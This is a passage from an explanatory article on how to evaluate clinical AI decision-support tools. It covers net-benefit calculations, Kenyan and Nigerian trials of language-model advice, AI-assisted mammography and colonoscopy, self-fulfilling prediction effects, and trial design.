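Both preferences are reasonable, but the experiments are reason for caution. A summary of options resembles the list of five diagnoses in Spitzer and colleagues' study, where radiologists agreed with wrong advice most often when it came in that format. Withholding a recommendation may lead to missed treatments, as it did for the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study. The survey asked for opinions but didn't test how respondents would act, and most of them worked in one university hospital system.

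### Why the display is part of the validation

The same prediction can lead to different decisions depending on how the software presents it. Calibration and decision curves use the risks the model calculates, which may differ from the risks clinicians think they are seeing.

Jabbour and colleagues rescaled the model's scores so that the cut-off for each disease appeared as 50 out of 100. This made the three scores easier to compare, but a score of 50 did not mean a 50% risk. If a hospital displayed ADNEX in this way with a cut-off of 10%, a 5% risk of ovarian cancer would appear as 25 and a 55% risk as 75. A surgeon who read 25 as a percentage would overestimate the woman's risk fivefold and might recommend an operation she did not need. Rescaling the displayed scores would not change the model's calibration curve.

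A calibrated model with a misleading display has therefore not been validated as an advisor. Evaluators need to test the version clinicians will see, including its colours, wording, explanations and rules for withholding predictions. If a developer later changes only the display, the calibration evidence still holds, but the evidence on how clinicians respond may not.

When a tool withholds some predictions, evaluators should still include the patients who received none and count the decisions clinicians made about them. Otherwise, they will measure the tool's performance only on the cases that were easy for it. They should also report missed cases and false alarms separately.

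## From better advice to patient outcomes

When researchers calculate net benefit from a dataset, they assume that clinicians always follow the tool's output and that the treatment helps as much as the decision threshold implies. The first assumption is doubtful, because clinicians in the experiments in the previous two sections ignored much good advice and accepted some bad advice. The second is wrong when patients never receive the treatment or when it works less well than expected.

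### The net benefit of clinician and tool together

An evaluator can avoid the first assumption by applying the net benefit formula to the decisions clinicians actually make. Treated patients with the event then count as true positives, and treated patients without it count as false positives, whatever the tool advised. The evaluator compares the net benefit for clinicians who have the tool with that for clinicians who don't.

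In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease and the decision threshold is 10%, so a false positive counts one ninth as much as a true positive. Clinicians working alone treat 70 of the patients with the disease and 90 of those without it. With the tool, they treat 75 and 140:

clinicians alone: 70/1000 − (90/1000) × 1/9 = 0.070 − 0.010 = 0.060

clinicians with the tool: 75/1000 − (140/1000) × 1/9 = 0.075 − 0.016 = 0.059

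With the tool, the clinicians found five more cases but also gave 50 more unnecessary treatments. At this threshold, finding five more cases makes up for only 45 unnecessary treatments, so their decisions became slightly worse.

This can happen even if the tool is better than the clinicians. Suppose it flags 78 patients with the disease and 110 without it. On their own, the clinicians would have left 10 of these sick patients and 100 of the healthy ones untreated. They would also have treated 2 sick patients and 80 healthy ones whom the tool doesn't flag. If they act on half of the additional flags but never withhold a treatment because a flag is missing, they end up with the 75 true and 140 false positives above.

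| | True positives | False positives | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 70 | 90 | 0.060 |
| Tool, if clinicians followed it exactly | 78 | 110 | 0.066 |
| Clinicians who use the tool only to add treatments | 75 | 140 | 0.059 |
| Clinicians who also drop half of the treatments it does not support | 74 | 100 | 0.063 |

A test on stored records would show a net benefit of 0.066, suggesting that the hospital should adopt the tool. But the hospital would gain nothing unless its clinicians also used the tool's results to decide against treating some patients.

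The result also depends on how well the treatment works. If it helped sick patients only half as much as the clinicians assumed, the correct threshold would be 18% and each false positive would count two ninths as much as a true positive. Net benefit would then be 0.050 without the tool and 0.044 with it, a much larger loss.

This calculation suits diseases that are already present when the clinician decides. It can go wrong for a future event that treatment prevents, such as a stroke, because a patient who avoids the event thanks to treatment looks like a false positive. Researchers then need to compare event rates between groups with and without the tool. A randomised trial that measures patients' health does this directly, so researchers don't have to assume that clinicians follow the advice or that the treatment works.

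### The Kenyan studies before the trial

Researchers have studied AI Consult, Penda Health's tool for checking clinicians' notes, in several stages. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined the first version, which clinicians had to open themselves. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found potentially harmful advice in 115 of them (7.8%). Clinicians adopted at least part of that advice in 67 cases, but follow-up reviews found no patients harmed by it. In 118 cases, the tool's advice reduced a risk in the clinician's original notes. In 62% of cases, clinicians changed nothing.

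The count of 118 against 67 favours the tool, but like accuracy, it doesn't measure how serious each change was. The harmful advice concerned both minor and major risks.

Penda then gave the rebuilt version, which runs in the background, to half of its clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* compares clinicians with and without the new version across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Physicians who rated the visits from the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. That meant one fewer diagnostic error for about every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for about every 14.

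These figures imply that clinicians without the tool made a treatment error in slightly more than half of visits. But when Penda called patients afterwards, only 4.3% of those whose clinicians lacked the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 3.8% of those whose clinicians had it. That difference could be due to chance. Most of the errors therefore had no effect that patients had noticed by the time of the call. Many illnesses in primary care get better whatever the clinician does, so even a large reduction in errors may change few short-term outcomes.

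The study also used language models to rate the visits, and their ratings showed a larger improvement than the physicians' did. GPT-4.1's ratings, for example, showed 22% fewer treatment errors. If the physicians' ratings are the standard, automatic grading alone would have overstated the benefit.

### The Kenyan trial

Agweyu and colleagues then ran the randomised trial described in the first section, in which 103 clinicians saw 9,691 patients. Research assistants phoned patients after 3 and 14 days, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered an adverse event such as a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription.

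Experts rated diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when clinicians had the tool. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool (2.2%) than without it (2.0%), but after adjustment the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77).

This reversal most likely arose because the two groups of patients were spread differently across clinics. Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinicians, who worked in different places and saw different numbers of patients. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, the raw percentages partly reflect differences between clinics.

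An invented example with two clinics shows how the direction can change:

| | Failures at clinic X | Failures at clinic Y | Both clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 38 of 2,000 (1.9%) |
| Without the tool | 16 of 400 (4.0%) | 16 of 1,600 (1.0%) | 32 of 2,000 (1.6%) |

Treatment fails less often with the tool than without it at each clinic, but more often with it overall. This is because half of the patients with the tool, but only a fifth of those without it, attended clinic X, where treatment fails more often.

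The adjusted analysis accounts for differences between clinics and between individual clinicians, and it stops one clinician with many patients and an unusual failure rate from dominating the result. This makes it a better guide to the tool's effect than the raw percentages. Also adjusting for patients' characteristics and clinicians' experience gave a similar odds ratio of 0.72 (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 1.03).

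Estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool. This is weaker support than 14 independent results would be, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

The confidence interval for the main result, 0.55 to 1.08, ranges from 45% lower odds of treatment failure to 8% higher odds. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, but the interval just excludes an effect that large. A separate analysis estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

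If the estimate of five is right, the tool prevents one failure for every 200 patients. The language model cost about four US cents per patient, or $8 per prevented failure, not counting software and training. That benefit would be well worth having, but the trial's results are also consistent with no benefit. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, said in an NPR story that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

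### Sound alerts and incomplete action

The trial also shows how clinicians responded to the tool's most urgent warnings, which appeared in red. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these outputs. They rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 284 cases.

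Clinicians ignored the advice completely in 232 cases, so in at least 484 of the 716 unjustified responses they had followed some or all of it. Few of the alerts were unsafe, so most of these clinicians had probably followed only part of sound advice. Calculating net benefit as if clinicians had followed every alert would therefore have overstated the tool's value.

Better advice about who is at risk can do little for patients who are then neither tested nor treated. Clinicians with the tool classified 1,447 adults as at risk of diabetes but tested only 74 of them. They also newly diagnosed 132 adults with high blood pressure, of whom 23 (17%) started treatment, compared with 36 of 153 (24%) diagnosed without the tool.

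Other features of the trial may have hidden a benefit. Clinicians in both groups worked in the same buildings and could share what they had learned from the tool. Penda already audited its clinicians and gave them feedback, which left less room for improvement. Fourteen days is also too short to see most effects of treating high blood pressure.

### Notes and patients in Nigeria

The Kenyan experts rated diagnoses and plans from the clinicians' notes. Clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into those notes, so the experts may partly have been grading the model's writing. A study in Kano, Nigeria, tested whether judgements based on notes agree with those of physicians who have seen the patient.

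For *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) enrolled 660 patients at two clinics. A community health worker examined each patient, wrote a care plan, read a language model's comments on it and then revised the plan. A physician then examined the same patient independently and provided the treatment, so the model's advice could not affect anyone's care. The physician later compared the health worker's two plans without knowing which was which. Because of an early software error, Abaluck and colleagues used these ratings only for the last 491 patients.

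In response to the model's comments, the health workers changed prescriptions for 54% of patients, diagnoses for 41% and tests for 33%. They said the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of cases.

The physicians saw little improvement. They found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and the share in the revised plans was about one percentage point lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share of plans with a missing drug fell from 38% to 36%, but the number of tests that physicians considered useless rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

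Academic physicians at a university and teaching hospital in Kano also reviewed the notes of 59 patients. Abaluck and colleagues chose these patients because the on-site physician had either rated the original plan as very harmful or seen a large change between the plans. The cases are not representative of all patients, but they allow a comparison of the academic and on-site physicians' assessments.

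| Judgements on the same 59 patients | Academic physicians, from notes | On-site physicians, who had examined them |
|---|---|---|
| Original plans with an error | 63% | 93% |
| Revised plans with an error | 48% | 90% |
| Original plan less harmful | 13% | 41% |
| Revised plan less harmful | 38% | 34% |

The academic physicians clearly preferred the revised plans, while the on-site physicians had no clear preference. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended more treatment. Either group may have been right. The academic physicians had more training and may have better understood the long-term risks, while the on-site physicians had met the patients and could judge whether more aggressive treatment would succeed. The study can't establish which group was right, but it shows that a preference for assisted notes is weak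 evidence of better care.

Laboratory tests provided a check that did not depend on either group's opinion. Abaluck and colleagues offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients who had relevant symptoms and belonged to a group in which the disease was likely. The table shows how the model's comments changed the health workers' own test orders, per 1,000 patients. A test order counts as unneeded if the patient had no relevant symptoms or tested negative.

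| | Malaria | Urinary tract infection | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in unneeded tests | −38 | +37 | +51 |
| Change in cases detected | −2 | +3 | +2 |

The changes in unneeded tests were statistically significant, but the changes in cases detected were all small enough to be due to chance. Taken at face value, the anaemia figures amount to about 25 more unneeded tests for each additional case detected. By the reasoning behind the decision threshold, that would be an improvement only if detecting one case were worth at least 25 unneeded tests. For malaria, the model's comments avoided about 19 tests for each additional missed case, which may be a bad trade-off for a disease that can kill quickly.

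The on-site physicians were also an imperfect standard. About 109 in every 1,000 patients tested for anaemia had it, and the physicians failed to order a test for about 100 of those 109. A plan that differed from the physician's could therefore be better for the patient.

The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. Its recommendations on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a health worker's plan away from the physician's as towards it. Health workers followed about a third of all recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. Letting them decide which advice to accept therefore did little to screen out the unhelpful advice. The dermatologists in an earlier section had similar trouble telling right advice from wrong.

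Abaluck and colleagues also gave the model the symptoms that the physicians had recorded. Its comments improved, but closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'. Missing information in the health workers' notes therefore only partly explains why the model failed to help.

The health workers knew that nobody would act on their plans, which may have made them less careful. They also said they would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a physician. The model might do better with the simpler cases that health workers usually manage alone.

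### Better detection in screening

Trials have found clearer benefits in tasks where the tool looks for one thing in an image. The largest of these trials, MASAI, randomised 105,934 women in Sweden's breast cancer screening programme. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the AI's output.

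*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises three analyses of the trial:

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI measured the decisions of radiologists and AI together. Radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers than two radiologists without it, made 44% fewer readings, and did not call back more healthy women for tests.

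Finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms. The researchers therefore also counted *interval cancers*, which appear after a normal screening result and before the next screening. If a screening programme finds dangerous cancers earlier, fewer should appear in that interval. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the rate was lower with AI by 0.21 per 1,000 women (95% confidence interval, 0.70 lower to 0.28 higher). The trial showed that AI did not increase interval cancers beyond the limit set in advance, but it did not show that AI reduced them.

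Screening with AI found about 1.4 additional cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the other additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, so finding them sooner could still mean earlier treatment. Others might never have caused harm. The higher sensitivity does not distinguish between these cases, because sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers (with AI, 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%). Finding a harmless cancer raises it as much as finding a deadly one. None of the three analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

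Colonoscopy trials show a similar pattern. In a trial of 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and 40.4% when they didn't. In another trial of 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1% and 20.3%. The first trial's gain was mostly in growths smaller than 10 mm, and neither trial measured whether fewer patients later developed cancer.

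*Augmentation or erosion?* also describes a study in which doctors' adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics began using AI routinely. The study compared two periods without randomisation, so something else may have caused the decline. If AI use did cause it, a hospital that adopts such a tool becomes more dependent on it, and patients do worse than before whenever the tool is unavailable.

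Saving time can be a benefit even when decisions do not improve. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports a trial in which 82 physicians diagnosed three written cases with or without Prof. Valmed, a language model approved for medical use in the European Union. They averaged 94 seconds per case with the model and 206 without it. Their leading diagnosis was correct in 33% of cases with the model and 35% without it.

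The model alone was also right 33% of the time, so there was little reason to expect better diagnoses from physicians who used it. It raised their average confidence from 39% to 57%, while their accuracy rose from 22% to 33%. Everett, Bunning and colleagues found in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* that a better model and a workflow designed for comparing its reasoning with the physician's can produce larger gains on written cases, but they call their results hypothesis-generating.

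### Predictions that change their own outcomes

Hospitals that adopt a tool without a trial can still monitor its performance, but the tool may change the outcomes they use to judge it. Suppose a model gives 100 high-risk patients a 60% risk of death and 100 low-risk patients a 20% risk. If doctors don't see these predictions, 60 of the high-risk patients and 20 of the low-risk patients die, so the predictions are correct.

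Doctors then start using the model. In one hospital, they give high-risk patients an extra treatment that prevents half of the deaths. In another, they decide that high-risk patients are too ill to benefit from their usual treatment and withhold it. The treatment had been helping, and 90 of these patients now die.

| | Deaths, high-risk group | Deaths, low-risk group | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before doctors use the model | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |
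| Doctors add an effective treatment | 30 | 20 | 0.57 |
| Doctors withhold an effective treatment | 90 | 20 | 0.85 |

Judged by AUROC alone, the model appears to get worse in the hospital where it saves 30 lives and better in the hospital where it leads to 30 more deaths. Anyone monitoring only that metric would remove the model from the first hospital and keep it in the second.

The second hospital's experience is a *self-fulfilling prophecy*, because the prediction of death leads doctors to act in ways that make death more likely. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) warn in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that even an accurate model can have this effect. *The risks of risk assessment* (2024) includes this effect among the problems of using predictions to choose treatments, which it calls causal blind spots.

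Calibration can also mislead. The second hospital would find that its high-risk patients die more often than predicted, and might raise their predicted risk from 60% to 90%. Doctors would then be even more certain that treatment was futile. The first hospital might lower its predicted risk from 60% to 30%. Doctors could then stop giving the treatment that had reduced the death rate, and the death rate would rise again.

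If a model's calibration is unchanged after its introduction, patients at each level of predicted risk are dying as often as they did before. Unless something else in their care has become worse, the model has not saved lives in any of these groups.

The difficulty comes from predicting what will happen to a patient without specifying the treatment. A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient needs to know the risk both with and without treatment. Ordinary records show only the outcome of the treatment the patient received, and doctors tend to treat sicker patients differently. Randomisation solves this problem by creating similar groups of patients, one whose doctors use the tool and one whose doctors do not. In the example, a comparison group would have had about 60 deaths among its high-risk patients, and comparing each hospital's deaths with that number would reveal the benefit in the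 first hospital and the harm in the second.

The problem is smaller for tools that detect existing disease. A surgeon's decision cannot change whether a tumour was malignant when ADNEX estimated its risk. The decision can still affect which patients get a definite diagnosis, because laboratories examine the tumours that surgeons remove and may never examine the others.

### The objection that trials are too slow

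Some developers and clinicians doubt that trials are practical for language models, because companies replace the models within months. The Kenyan trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025 and was published about a year later. Its tool used GPT-4o, which newer models had already overtaken, so Agweyu and colleagues describe their findings as a "temporal benchmark". The wait was longer for MASAI, which enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022 and whose results on interval cancers appeared in January 2026.

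Waiting can also harm patients. Penda's clinics see more than 1,000 patients a day. If the tool prevents five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, as estimated, withholding it from everyone for a month would allow about 150 avoidable failures. If the true effect is at the unfavourable end of the range, giving it to everyone for a month would cause about 30.

A *randomised rollout* reduces this conflict. A health system that cannot introduce a tool everywhere at once can randomly choose which clinicians receive it first, then compare their patients with those of clinicians still waiting. This takes little longer than an ordinary rollout. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled nearly 10,000 patients in 12 weeks, so most of the delay came after data collection.

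Rare outcomes are harder to study this way. At more than 1,000 visits a day, Penda could reach Mateen's figure of 139,000 patients in less than five months, if it could follow up every one of them. But patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional patient of that clinician adds less information. Statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

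where m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are. Dividing the number of patients by the design effect gives the number of independent patients who would provide the same information. Agweyu and colleagues planned for a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per clinician, which implies a ρ of about 0.0056. Their planned 9,000 patients were therefore worth about 6,000 independent ones. With 139,000 patients and still only 100 clinicians, the design effect would be about 8.8, and the patients would be worth only about 16,000 independent ones. Studying 15 times as many patients would provide less than three times as much information. A trial of small effects therefore needs many more clinicians, and probably several health systems, as well as more patients.

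Developers can also use *staged evaluation*, in which a tool must pass cheaper tests before researchers start a large trial. The Kenyan researchers moved from an audit of 100 cases to a review of 1,469 records, then to the comparison of 39,849 visits and finally to the trial. The early stages revealed that clinicians often did not open the first version or act on its advice, and Penda changed the design before the trial began. Staged evaluation saves time when a tool fails early, but the earlier stages cannot replace the trial. The Kenyan tool passed them, and its effect on patients is still uncertain.

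A new version of an AI system may not need a full trial if researchers can show how it differs from the old one. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares version 1.7 of the system, which was used in MASAI, with version 2.1. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, compared with 87.1% for the older one, and to 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0%. A screening programme could reasonably expect the new version to send more of the visible cancers to two radiologists, but the comparison gives no reason to expect fewer interval cancers. It would also need to check how many healthy women receive the highest score, since each of them requires a second reading.

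This kind of comparison is harder for a language model that gives open-ended advice. A new version might be more accurate but write longer comments, and clinicians might then read fewer of them. A health system could give each new version to a random half of its clinicians while the rest keep the old one. Comparing the two groups would show whether the change helped, without withdrawing the tool from everyone. To learn whether either version is better than no tool, the health system would still need a few clinicians to work without one.

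Monitoring alone is the fastest option, and it can detect sudden failures, such as a model that stops giving alerts or recommends a dangerous dose. It provides much weaker evidence of benefit. Without a comparison group, a health system cannot tell the effect of a new model from that of a milder flu season or a change in staff. A good prediction can also look wrong because treatment prevented the predicted outcome.

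Some findings will also still apply when newer models replace the one tested. Most of the Kenyan tool's red alerts were sound, yet clinicians fully followed fewer than a fifth of them. Fewer than a fifth of the patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure in that group started treatment. A more accurate model might write more convincing alerts, but its effect on patients would still depend on clinicians acting on the alerts and patients receiving the treatment.
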